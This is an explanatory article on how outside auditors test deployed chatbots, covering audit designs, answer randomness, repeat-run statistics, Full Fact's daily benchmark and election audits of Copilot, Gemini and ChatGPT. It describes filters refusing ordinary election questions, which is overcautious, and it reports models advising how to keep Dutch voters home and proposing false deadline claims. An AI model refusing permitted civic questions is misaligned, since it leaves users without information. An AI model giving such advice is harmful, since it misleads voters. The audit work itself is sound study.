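# How journalists and researchers audit deployed chatbots from the outside

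## What an outside audit is and how a chatbot differs from a search engine

An outside audit is a systematic test of a publicly deployed system by people who do not work for its maker and can see only what its users or paying developers see. Journalists, academics and campaign groups audit chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which answer typed questions in ordinary prose. They want to know, for instance, how often a chatbot gets the news wrong, or whether it serves some users worse than others. The companies hold the records that would settle such questions but rarely share them, so auditors query the chatbot and study its responses.

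*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm audit as sending a system repeated queries and inferring from the outputs how it works inside and what effects it may have. The method is older than chatbots. Early audits examined search engines, social networks and online shops, and the researchers who ran them borrowed the idea from fieldwork on racial discrimination. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) counted 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms.

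### From landlords to platforms

A landlord who turns away Black tenants will seldom admit it in a survey. In *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, Gaddis (2017) gives this as the main reason for audit studies. People shade their answers toward what sounds respectable, so researchers watch what they do instead. In a paired housing test, two people with matching incomes and household details, one white and one Black, separately ask an agent about the same advertised home. Each then writes down what the agent said and showed. In *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, Oh and Yinger (2015) trace these tests to partnerships between scholars and community groups in the 1950s. In the 2012 US national study, the share of tests in which the white buyer saw more houses was 9 percentage points larger than the share in which the equally qualified Black buyer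 saw more.

*Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (Riach and Rich, 2002) recounts how British sociologists sent matched actors to apply for jobs and homes in 1967, and how others replaced the actors with pairs of written job applications in 1969. That same year, the sociologist Robin Ward objected that minority testers might, knowingly or not, behave in ways that led them to find the discrimination they were looking for. Written applications avoided this problem because no tester's behaviour could affect the result, and researchers could control every word and publish the text afterwards. They are the cleanest form of the matched-pair test, in which two queries differ in only one feature, so that a difference in the answers can be traced to that feature. A chatbot prompt is much more like a written application than an actor, since researchers can control and publish its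 exact wording.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. It opens with SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so the company arranged the ranking to put its own flights first, often ahead of shorter and cheaper ones. Its president told Congress that the company had built the system for this purpose. Executives don't usually admit such things, and one odd screen proves little without an admission, so the evidence has to come from a pattern over many searches.

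The move to platforms shifted the focus of audits from large groups to single companies. A housing study estimates how common discrimination is among many agents, none of whom matters individually. Google's share of search reached 98 percent in some countries, so an audit of search is in practice an audit of Google. Sandvig and colleagues expected such an audit to resemble investigative reporting more than a survey, and to meet organized corporate opposition. It also raises the question of whether the company meant its system to behave that way, which a study of prevalence doesn't have to answer.

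### Five designs and what each takes for granted

In a code audit, researchers read the program itself. *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), a British survey of audit methods from the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes an Australian court case against the hotel site Trivago in which computer scientists reviewed the ranking algorithm and explained to the court which features counted most. A code audit assumes that someone who reads the code can tell what it will do. That was already doubtful in 2014, when expert programmers publicly disagreed about what a published part of Reddit's ranking code did. Code audits are a worse fit for language models, because a model's behaviour comes from training and mostly isn't written down as rules.

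In a noninvasive user audit, researchers question a platform's users without testing the platform itself. In 2020, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, polled people about where they had come across misinformation on COVID-19, and they named social media as one of the largest sources. The results of such an audit depend on users' memory and candor, and on a sample varied enough to include the people whom the platform treats badly. Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which self-reports differed from measured behavior as much as half the time.

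In a scraping audit, a program sends many queries to a service and records the answers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested one Netflix web address after another and found 76,897 micro-genres of film, including "Critically-acclaimed Emotional Underdog Movies". This worked because the genres formed a countable list and each had a fixed address. A harmless change to a page's layout can break a scraper, and scrapers may violate a site's terms of use.

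The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes a closely related method, the API audit. An API is a programming interface that lets outside developers' software send requests to a company's system and receive replies. In the Gender Shades study, for example, researchers sent photographs of faces to commercial facial-recognition APIs and found that accuracy varied with skin color and gender. A chatbot's API lets developers send prompts to the model, usually without the layers that the company adds for ordinary users. The institute warned in 2021 that an API may not return what the website shows, and this matters much more for chatbots than it did for social media.

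A simulated-user audit, which Sandvig's group called a "sock puppet audit," tests a system with invented accounts or user histories. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used a program to play 30 invented people, each combining a psychological vulnerability with an intent. Each person was paired with each of nine models three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. This method assumes that the system treats an invented person as it would a real one. Where accounts are involved, it also assumes that they stay as the researchers set them up, so that any difference in results between two accounts comes only from their profiles. Because even plain scraping now often needs software that operates a browser as a person would, Urman and colleagues classify studies by whether the researchers modeled a particular kind of user,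 rather than by the software used.

The last type is the crowdsourced audit, in which recruited real users ask the questions or donate their results. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five, partly because paying people to use a website is legally safer than using a script. In their informal example, travelers on a site named BiddingForTravel pooled their bids for Priceline hotel rooms and came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false. Pooling like this requires results that can be compared, which was easy for the travelers because each bid was a number and either succeeded or failed.

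### One question on its way through a chat product

A chat product is the website or app that ordinary users talk to, including everything the company adds to the model. Suppose someone in Rotterdam opens one and types, "Can I vote by post in the European election?"

The product puts a system prompt in front of that sentence before sending both to the model. The system prompt contains the company's standing instructions, which users normally cannot see and which can take precedence over the users' own. *Position is Power* (2025) reports that OpenAI ranks platform messages first, then messages from developers who build on the model, then the user's. The product may also add material from memory, such as facts saved from earlier chats. If our voter asked last month about moving to Canada, the answer may focus more on voting from abroad. Personalization means changes in the answers that come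 from a user's stored memory, past chats, settings or location.

Next the product routes the request to a model. Companies can send different accounts, or different requests from one account, to different versions of the model without announcing it. The model may also search the web, and its answer then depends partly on which pages the search returns that day.

The chatbot then writes its answer one word (strictly, one fragment of a word) at a time. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with that word added. Whether the answer starts with "Yes" or "That depends" affects everything after it. The random picking is the most obvious source of nondeterminism, which means that the same prompt can get different answers on different runs.

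A filter may still block the answer. In 2024, Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, responded to many election questions with a stock refusal and referred users to Microsoft's search engine. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, inferred from the web page's code that there was a separate blocking layer on top of the model. If nothing blocks the answer, the product formats it, perhaps adds links, and displays it.

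How much of this can an outsider see or turn off? Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, had to work that out layer by layer in order to put identical questions to chat products and APIs. Fitted to the steps above, the position in spring 2026 was roughly this:

| Step | Can an outsider see it? | Can an outsider switch it off? |
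|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Only in circulated copies, possibly incomplete or stale | Not in the chat product; API requests carry none by default |
| Memory and settings | Mostly | Yes, apart from hidden signals such as a browser fingerprint |
| Routing to a model | The model's name, but not the exact version | No |
| Web search | Often, when the product displays it | In ChatGPT and Claude yes, in Gemini no |
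| Random choice of words | Only by asking again | No; some APIs offer settings that reduce it |
| Output filter | Only when it visibly blocks something | No |
| Displayed answer | Yes | Auditors can strip the formatting |

Wang and colleagues began each question to Gemini with an instruction not to search the web, and they count web search among the things they held constant. That claim seems too strong, because the model may ignore the instruction. The instruction also adds words that few ordinary users would type.

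The steps also affect one another. *Caught in the Cascade* (Neumann and Singh, 2025) describes a hypothetical support chatbot that receives the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The chatbot retrieves recent messages about deadlines and late nights from its memory, then selects a workplace protocol based on its therapeutic guidelines, and a safety filter escalates the case as probable burnout. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but an outside tester sees only the escalation and cannot tell which step produced it.

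### What stops working

An auditor of SABRE could check whether each screen listed an American flight first. Studies of search engines and job sites also use ranked lists, in which position is a number. A chatbot gives the voter in Rotterdam a paragraph, which might be right about the Netherlands, wrong about the deadline and silent on citizens abroad, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as an error. Free prose about politics or health is much harder to grade than questions with fixed answers, and even those take work. Wang and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice and numeric tests, and still needed pattern-matching software, a second language model to pull out the answers, and a manual check of 1,280 items, which agreed with the software on 98.7 percent of them.

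A chatbot conversation also continues after the first reply, whereas a search ends when the results appear. The user's second message depends on that reply, so two runs that start with the same message can diverge, and after a few turns there is no common query to compare. In the mental-health audit, the repeated runs used the same user profile but no script. If the researchers had written every user message in advance, the runs would have stayed comparable, but the invented user would sometimes have responded to things the chatbot had not said.

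The most serious loss is probably the sampling frame, the full list from which an audit draws its sample. Housing researchers could use the advertisements in the local newspaper as theirs. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, who send billions of prompts a day, and no outsider has a list of those prompts. Auditors mostly write the questions themselves, and a failure rate of 30 percent then means that the chatbot failed on 30 percent of the questions they wrote.

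Text borrowed from other sources can be unsuitable for testing a chatbot. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, examined a set of tweets in African American English that earlier researchers had used to test language models for bias. Each tweet was paired with a crowdworker's "translation" into standard English. People do not write to a shopping assistant the way they tweet. In over 10 percent of the pairs, the original also contained more swear words than its translation, so a model might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. For their own audit of Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, Harvey and colleagues generated new questions in several dialects. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritized dialects, and typing errors widened the gap.

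A chatbot's behavior can also change over time. Stanusch and colleagues put 100 election questions to Copilot in ten languages, twice each, for a total of 2,000 queries. It blocked 93 percent of the questions on the European election in English and 23 percent in Greek. Three months later they repeated part of the test by hand, and the rate for English had fallen from 90 percent to 30. The second round was smaller, so the size of the drop is approximate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. They found the change by accident, and anyone still relying on the first figure by then would have been describing the chatbot inaccurately.

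### Five things to settle before asking anything

Auditors can still test a chatbot, but they have to make choices that the format of the newspaper page or the results list used to fix. Two careful teams can choose differently and report different numbers for the same product.

1. Where to measure. The chat product is what people use, but it is slow to test: Wang and colleagues held themselves to 150 queries per three-hour window. An API is faster and easier to control, and may behave differently.

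2. Who asks. A fresh browser with no history makes runs comparable, though it resembles hardly anyone who has used a chatbot for a year. Invented histories and recruited users come closer to real use and bring in more that the auditor cannot hold constant.

3. What to ask. Neutral questions show what a curious person might meet. A leading prompt, which takes a false claim for granted or asks the chatbot to repeat it, probes for weakness, and its failure rate says little about ordinary use.

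4. How often. Stanusch's group ran each question twice, the mental-health audit held each conversation three times, and Wang's group asked everything five times. Repeats give the test-retest agreement, meaning how often two runs of the same question under the same conditions give the same result. They cannot show whether the product will behave the same way next month.

5. How to grade. Journalists, subject experts or another language model can do the marking, against a standard that somebody has to write down first. For the voter in Rotterdam, that standard has to say whether a correct rule with the wrong deadline is a pass.

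## Asking the same questions every day: Full Fact's 2026 benchmark

In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading AI chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out that autumn and is the first in a series the charity plans to publish over a year. Most auditors ask each question once or a few times. Asking daily can show whether a wrong answer was a fluke or the chatbot's usual answer, and whether the chatbot later started getting it right.

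Fact checkers and data scientists at the charity graded the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some were simple factual queries, and others touched contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. The charity published its questions and benchmark answers in an appendix. It tested several chatbots; the trade site Disrupts, in *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, puts the number at five. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, which describes the project, sets out five criteria:

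- Factuality: the claims are accurate and checkable, and the answer represents the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: the chatbot admits uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: the information is current, and the chatbot recognizes when its knowledge may be stale.
- Consistency: the same question gets materially the same answer over time and in different wordings.
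- Civic responsibility: answers on democratically important questions are balanced and don't amplify misinformation.

Full Fact called the results mixed, which is milder than the headline in Disrupts. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. Their recurring weakness was presenting old information as current or missing that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between its four nations, so a reader in Cardiff could get an answer that was correct elsewhere in the UK but not in Wales. The chatbots varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one where a model failed to give a coherent answer at all.

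A chatbot can fully meet Full Fact's consistency criterion and still be wrong every day. Consistency can also conflict with timeliness, because a good chatbot has to change its answer when the facts change. If a benefit rate goes up on a Monday, a chatbot that repeats Sunday's figure is consistent but out of date. Anyone running a daily test therefore needs a dated answer key to distinguish changes in the facts from changes in the chatbot.

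Daily repetition also creates a lot of grading work. Asking each question once a day for ten weeks yields 70 answers per chatbot, so 22 questions and five chatbots produce 7,700 answers. This probably explains why the list of hand-graded questions is short. Seventy answers on voter ID show clearly how a chatbot handles that question, but not how it handles questions about pensions or school places.

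Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead used new questions each day. Over fourteen days in February 2026, they asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day reporting from six BBC News regional services. The best systems scored over 90 percent on multiple-choice questions about events from a few hours earlier. Using so many questions gives a much firmer estimate of how well a chatbot handles fresh news in general. But each chatbot answered each question only once, so lower scores on a given day could mean that the chatbot had got worse or that the news was harder. The study also can't show whether a chatbot would have answered the same question differently on another day.

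### Why the same question gets different answers

When the voter in Rotterdam asks about voting by post, the model might give "Yes" a 70 percent chance of being the first word and "That" a 30 percent chance. About three runs in ten would then begin the more cautious answer.

The temperature setting, T, controls how strongly the random pick favors the most likely option. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the odds stay at 70 to 30. At T = 0.5, the software squares the probabilities to get 0.49 and 0.09, so after rescaling it picks "Yes" 84 percent of the time. As T approaches zero, it always picks "Yes", which engineers call greedy decoding.

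Small chances of choosing a less likely word fragment add up over a long answer. If the most likely fragment had a 99 percent chance at every step, the chatbot would choose it all the way through a 200-fragment answer only 13 percent of the time. Most of the departures are harmless changes of wording, but some turn a correct deadline into a wrong one.

An auditor who sets the temperature to zero through an API can still get different answers to the same question, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model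 does an enormous number of such additions for each word.

The order of the additions depends on how many other people are using the service. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the mechanism. To save time, a server processes many people's requests together in a batch, whose size varies with demand. The chips' software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size, so the voter's question goes through slightly different arithmetic at noon than at four in the morning.

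Engineers long blamed the variation on rounding combined with chips doing many calculations at once. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) follows researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in calling that explanation incomplete, because processing exactly the same batch twice can produce identical numbers. The batch itself varies, and an outside auditor can't control which other users' requests are in it. The researchers also wrote replacement software whose results do not depend on batch size, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the programs that companies use to serve models have begun to adopt it. An outsider usually can't tell whether a given chatbot uses it.

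The differences are in the last digits, so they change the chosen word only where the top two candidates are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. For *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), researchers sent OpenAI's API thousands of requests with a fixed seed, the number that is supposed to make the random picks repeatable. The outputs still diverged, but rarely, and at a small number of positions. Because every later word builds on the earlier ones, a single changed word can alter the rest of the text. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that the model completes with "eggs" on one run, after which the text can be entirely different. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* warns that the effect is large enough to upset benchmark results.

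Rounding is probably a minor problem for someone testing a chat product, because the product already chooses words at random, which causes much more variation. Rounding still contributes, since *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the word probabilities themselves, which may affect output at any temperature. It should mainly worry people who test an API at temperature zero and conclude that one run is enough.

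Many companies send requests to different versions of a model and also use models with routing inside them. In a "mixture of experts" model, each word fragment passes through only some of the model's parts. The selection can depend on server load and tiny numerical differences, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The same open model can also perform differently at different hosting companies, which may compress it differently or wrap the prompt in a different template. As a result, two auditors who correctly name the same model may not have tested the same thing.

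Search results change too. A new government page may appear between two runs, or an outdated one may rise in the ranking, even if the model stays the same.

Finally, companies change the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that a provider can put a new version behind an old name without telling anyone. OpenAI warned developers in 2024 that identical requests might get slightly different outputs over time, and its API included a field called system_fingerprint to help them track changes. The field told developers only that something had changed, and people using the chat product didn't get it at all.

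### How many runs it takes to see an error

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong postal deadline in 10 percent of runs. An auditor who asks once has a 90 percent chance of seeing a correct answer and may well report that the chatbot gets the deadline right. If the auditor asks five times, the chance that all five answers are correct is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent, so the auditor is still more likely to miss the error than to catch it.

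| Runs | Chance of missing an error that appears in 10% of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 29 | 4.7% |
| 70 | 0.06% |

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error at least once, a tester needs 29 runs if the error appears in 10 percent of runs, and 299 if it appears in 1 percent.

The calculation also works backwards, giving the highest error rate that is still plausible after an auditor has asked n times and found no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After ten clean runs, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as roughly 30 percent (26 percent by the exact formula). Seventy clean runs, or ten weeks of daily questions, lower the limit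 to about 4 percent, but no number of clean runs lowers it to zero.

All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that the true error rate stays constant, but both assumptions are doubtful in real audits. Twenty runs within one minute may all draw on the same faulty web page and so provide little more information than a single run. Spreading the runs over weeks avoids that problem but may combine results from two versions of the product. A chatbot that makes no errors for five weeks and then errs in 20 percent of runs for the next five has an overall error rate of 10 percent, which was not its rate in either period.

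### Noise or change

Something may have happened between Sunday and Monday, as Full Fact's title suggests, but a chatbot that never changes will also sometimes answer a question wrong one day and right the next. With a constant error rate of 10 percent, the chance of this on any two consecutive days is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent. Ten weeks contain 69 pairs of consecutive days, so an auditor should expect about six "wrong, then right" pairs on a single question by chance.

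Daily results help researchers distinguish random errors from a change in the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 35 of the 70 days. If each day's result is like a coin toss, the series will switch between right and wrong about 35 times. It will switch only once if the chatbot was wrong every day until the company fixed the problem halfway through. The pattern can be just as informative when errors are rarer. If seven errors fell at random over 70 days, the chance of all seven landing on consecutive days would be about 1 in 19 million.

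The causes described above differ in how long their effects last:

| Cause | How long a difference lasts | Likely pattern in a daily series |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | One answer | Errors scattered over the whole period |
| Rounding and batching | One answer | Scattered, and hard to tell from random choice |
| Routing | One answer, or as long as the company keeps a rule | Scattered errors or a block of them |
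| Search results | Hours to weeks | A block on the questions that depend on the changed pages |
| Update to the model or system prompt | Until the next update | A lasting step, possibly on several questions at once |

Stanusch's group found that Copilot blocked far fewer English election questions after three months, but two rounds of testing couldn't show when the drop happened. Daily testing would have dated it to within about a day, and the researchers could then have looked for a product announcement or news event on that date. Even with a date, a lasting shift in the answers could come from a new model, an edited system prompt or a corrected government web page. Researchers can narrow down the cause by checking the links in the answers and by including a few questions that need no web search. If the answers to those questions change on the same day, the search results are unlikely to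 be the cause.

One answer a day is weak evidence about any particular day, though. Suppose an auditor asks a question ten times on Sunday and gets nine wrong answers, then asks it ten times on Monday and gets one. If nothing had changed, a split that lopsided would turn up in only about one in 900 such comparisons. A sensible compromise is to ask once a day and, whenever the answer seems to have shifted, repeat the question several times that same day.

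Twenty-two questions and five chatbots make 110 series of answers, and a test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time will flag five or six of them even if nothing changed. An auditor who scans all 110 and publishes the most dramatic one has therefore found very little. Grading can also be inconsistent over time. A fact checker who marks an answer "misleading" in week two may let the same sentence pass in week nine. Graders can guard against this by marking the answers in shuffled order, with the dates hidden, and by marking some of them twice.

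The same caution applies to comparing answers before and after an event. In an August analysis, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity wrote about them. The charity counted dozens of major errors. A chatbot that gets a claim wrong half the time will, by chance, be wrong before the article and right afterwards in a quarter of single before-and-after pairs, so one such pair is not enough to credit the article with the change. That would require several runs on each side and, ideally, a similar false claim that nobody had fact-checked, for comparison.

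### What a screenshot can prove

Most complaints about chatbots start with a screenshot. A genuine screenshot proves that the chatbot gave that answer at least once, and sometimes that is enough. If a company has said that its chatbot never gives instructions for a certain poison, one example disproves the claim. One case may also justify action if the harm is serious enough, even without an estimate of how often it happens.

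A screenshot is almost no help in estimating how often a chatbot makes an error. If a tester asked exactly once and got the error, the 95 percent interval for the true rate (the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. A screenshot posted online is even weaker evidence, because people share striking answers rather than dull correct ones, and the reader doesn't know how many attempts were made. ChatGPT alone receives billions of prompts a day, so an answer that occurs once in a million prompts still reaches thousands of people daily.

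A company's reply that it "could not reproduce" the answer is weak evidence if somebody there tried only three times. Three tries will miss an error that appears in 10 percent of runs 73 percent of the time. The company may also have since fixed the problem, or tested from a different kind of account. A screenshot can leave out earlier messages in which the user told the chatbot to play a role, and anyone can edit the text of a web page before taking the picture. A share link, which opens a copy of the conversation on the company's own site, is harder to fake, but it can disappear and may not show the user's saved memories or settings.

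### What counts as reproducing a result

If identical prompts can get different answers, a second team should be able to reproduce the first team's error rate, within the margin that chance allows, but not the exact text. Suppose one team finds 7 errors in 70 runs, a rate of 10 percent with a 95 percent interval from about 5 to 19 percent. A second team finds 3 in 70, a rate of 4 percent with an interval from 1.5 to 12 percent. The first rate is more than twice the second, but chance could explain the difference. If the second team instead finds 25 errors in 70, its interval runs from about 25 to 47 percent, and chance is no longer a good explanation. Then either the product has changed or the two teams did something differently.

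These intervals apply to repeated runs of a single question. Pooling 70 runs of each of 22 questions gives 1,540 runs, but the sample is still only 22 questions.

The second team also needs a published figure to compare its results with. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, defends reporting only combined results for all chatbots. It argues that the weakness is industry-wide and that a ranking would draw undue attention to the worst performer. That is a fair worry about rankings, but a team that reruns the test on a single chatbot can't check its result against a combined figure.

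To find out why two results differ, the teams have to compare their records. For every run, an auditor should keep:

- the exact prompt, including punctuation and any earlier messages in the conversation
- the date and time, with the time zone
- the model label that the product displays, and any version code that the API returns
- the account type: logged out, free or paid, new or with a history
- the location from which the request appears to come
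- the settings, including language, memory, web search and, on an API, temperature
- the full output with its links, exactly as the chatbot gave it
- a share link where the product offers one, and an archived copy of the page

An auditor can hold some of these constant as well as record them. Stanusch and colleagues used the same browser settings for all their automated tests and, where applicable, a Dutch IP address. For manual tests, they advised using a clean browser, a private window and a new conversation for each prompt, so that one answer doesn't affect the next.

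Auditors should log failed runs too, and decide beforehand how to count them. Suppose a chatbot gives an incoherent answer or none at all on 10 of 70 days, and a wrong answer on 6 of the other 60. Its error rate is 10 percent if auditors leave out the failed runs and 23 percent if they count them as errors.

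## Chat product or API: two tests of where to measure

Researchers who want large numbers of answers usually test through an API, but their results apply to the chat product only if the two give similar answers. In 2024 Google's Gemini refused ten election prompts on its website, while Google's models refused none of them through the API. In 2026 Wang and colleagues measured the difference for seven chatbots and found it modest on average but very large on some tests.

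### A search-engine scraper meets a chatbot

*Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines* (2024) describes how AI Forensics, an NGO that investigates online platforms, adapted its scrapers for Microsoft's Copilot. The system has four parts. A prompt generator fills the blanks in question templates with names of parties, countries or topics, and translates the results. In its first use, it turned 119 templates into 11,164 prompts. A scheduler sets when each prompt goes out and how often it is repeated. The scraper operates a browser as a person would, types the prompt and saves the whole conversation. A proxy router sends the traffic through a server in the right country, so that a question about Dutch politics appears to come from the Netherlands.

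All of this would work just as well on a search engine. AI Forensics' best-known test also avoided grading prose by counting refusals instead.

In spring 2024 the group and *Nieuwsuur*, a Dutch television news program, asked chatbots to write political campaigns. Copilot's plan for discouraging Dutch voters included spreading "deliberately incorrect information" and the slogan "the EU wants to ban our cheese". After *Nieuwsuur* told the companies about the results, Google and then Microsoft made their chatbots refuse election questions. For *Chatbots*, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues tested in July 2024 how consistently the chatbots refused.

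Copilot's stock refusal never varied, so a program could count refusals almost without error. Across ten languages, Copilot blocked 502 of 1,000 queries about the European election and 542 of 1,000 about the American one. The rates varied widely by language. On the European election, Copilot blocked 90 percent of the English queries, 80 percent of the Polish, 74 percent of the Italian and 58 percent of the Spanish, but only 28 percent of the German, although German has more native speakers in the EU than any other language. The later book chapter by Stanusch and colleagues puts the English figure at 93 percent. Each language had only 50 questions per election, all written by the researchers, but the gap between Polish and German is too large to be explained by chance.

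Small changes in wording also affected how often Copilot blocked prompts. Romano and colleagues tested a further 500 prompts, varying the words that named the election. Copilot blocked 98 percent of prompts containing "US presidential" and 84 percent of those with just "US". It blocked 81 percent of those with "European parliamentary" and 62 percent of those with "Euro". The filter seems to react more to particular phrases than to the subject.

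The scraper worked only on Copilot, so the researchers typed 100 prompts into Gemini and ChatGPT by hand, using 20 questions in five languages. Gemini refused 98 of them. ChatGPT had no comparable filter and answered nearly everything, sometimes wrongly. For example, it stated that no EU member state makes voting in European elections compulsory, when five do. Romano and colleagues regard refusal as the safer behavior on elections. Our voter in Rotterdam, who wants to know about postal ballots, might reasonably disagree. The refusal rate can't show who is right because it doesn't measure how good the answers would have been.

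In a much smaller test, the researchers sent ten English prompts from the campaign investigation to three Google models and eight OpenAI models through their APIs. Gemini's website had refused all ten prompts after Google's change in April, but none of the 110 API replies was a refusal. Five of the eleven models gave direct advice on how to keep Dutch voters at home, and one Google model proposed spreading false claims about registration deadlines.

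Ten prompts is a small sample, and the website and API tests were nearly three months apart. Still, the difference between ten refusals out of ten on the website and none out of thirty from Google's models through the API is hard to attribute to chance. Google had apparently added the filter to its product without changing the underlying models. An auditor who tested only the API would have concluded that Google had ignored the complaint, while one who tested only the website would have missed that any developer could still build a propaganda tool on Google's models.

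### What became of the 2024 results

Those refusal rates had changed by the retest three months later, when Copilot's rates were roughly 30 percent in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. Its treatment of the languages had become more equal mostly because it was blocking less in English and Polish. AI Forensics' *Searching for Moderation*, a test of the search feature that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2024, found its election refusals less consistent than those of Copilot and Gemini. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, which studied three German state elections that year, reported that its work had made Copilot's German safeguards substantially more reliable. It also complained that poor access to data had limited its tests of other chatbots.

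By 2026 auditors were mostly checking whether election answers were right. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies disinformation, graded answers ahead of the American midterms. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89 percent of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent and Grok 4.3 66 percent. Accuracy on generic prompts dropped by 16 percent in Spanish, so language still mattered two years later, but now it affected the quality of the answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of the election answers. Both studies required someone to define an acceptable answer, which AI Forensics had not needed to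 do because it counted stock refusals.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the closest continuation of search-page scraping. It studied AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model, and featured snippets, which are passages taken from web pages. Both can appear in boxes above the ordinary results. In April 2025 the researchers ran 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care from a New York address without logging in. They drew 1,037 of the queries from a public log of real Bing searches, which is about as close to a sampling frame as anyone has come in this field. The rest were neutral, positive and negative versions of 157 yes-or-no questions.

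An AI Overview appeared on 84 percent of the result pages. On the 322 pages that showed both boxes, their answers conflicted about a third of the time, most often over a number such as an age or a duration. The comparison is clever because it needs no medical answer key, but it can't show which box was wrong. Only 11 percent of the overviews included advice to see a doctor or other professional.

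Hu and colleagues also found 157 overviews that were in the page's code but hidden from the user. The hidden overviews agreed with the snippet 31 percent of the time, against 67 percent for visible ones, and often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. The researchers left them out of the main results. An auditor who scraped the code without checking what the browser displayed would have blamed Google for answers it had hidden from users.

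### Seven chatbots by two routes

AI Forensics had compared the website and the API on ten prompts. Wang and colleagues at Stanford made the same comparison with 102,048 responses collected between March and May 2026. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude (Anthropic's chatbot) and two of Gemini on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Six benchmarks cover general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense. To save time, the researchers used a shortened version of these six, with 858 questions instead of 28,659. The other three test for social bias, expert knowledge and flattery.

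Every question went to both routes five times. The difficulty was making sure that nothing except the route differed:

- Each run started in a new browser profile, with memory and chat history off, so earlier sessions could not color the answers.
- The program held each question back until every chat window and API connection was ready, then sent it to all of them within seconds. Otherwise a company might have updated its model between the two measurements.
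- The researchers turned off web search and other tools where they could, since an API request uses none by default.
- Within each company, all accounts had the same subscription tier and used the same network, in case the company sends different customers to different models.
- The same software stripped the formatting from both sets of answers and graded them.

These controls are unusually thorough, but the paper describes one of them inconsistently. The main text describes a new conversation for every question, while an appendix describes the 200 questions of the bias test as running one after another in a single session, with earlier questions still in the chatbot's context. Wang and colleagues repeated that test with separate conversations for two of the chatbots, and the scores barely changed (from 84.0 to 83.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 93.9 to 93.7 for GPT 5.3 Instant),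 so the inconsistency probably didn't matter much. A bigger limitation is that all the accounts were paid, and the ChatGPT accounts were on the Enterprise plan for businesses. People who use these products for free may get different answers.

### A small average with large gaps inside it

The chat products scored 3.4 percentage points lower than the APIs on average, with a 95 percent interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven chatbots scored lower in the chat product, by 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking).

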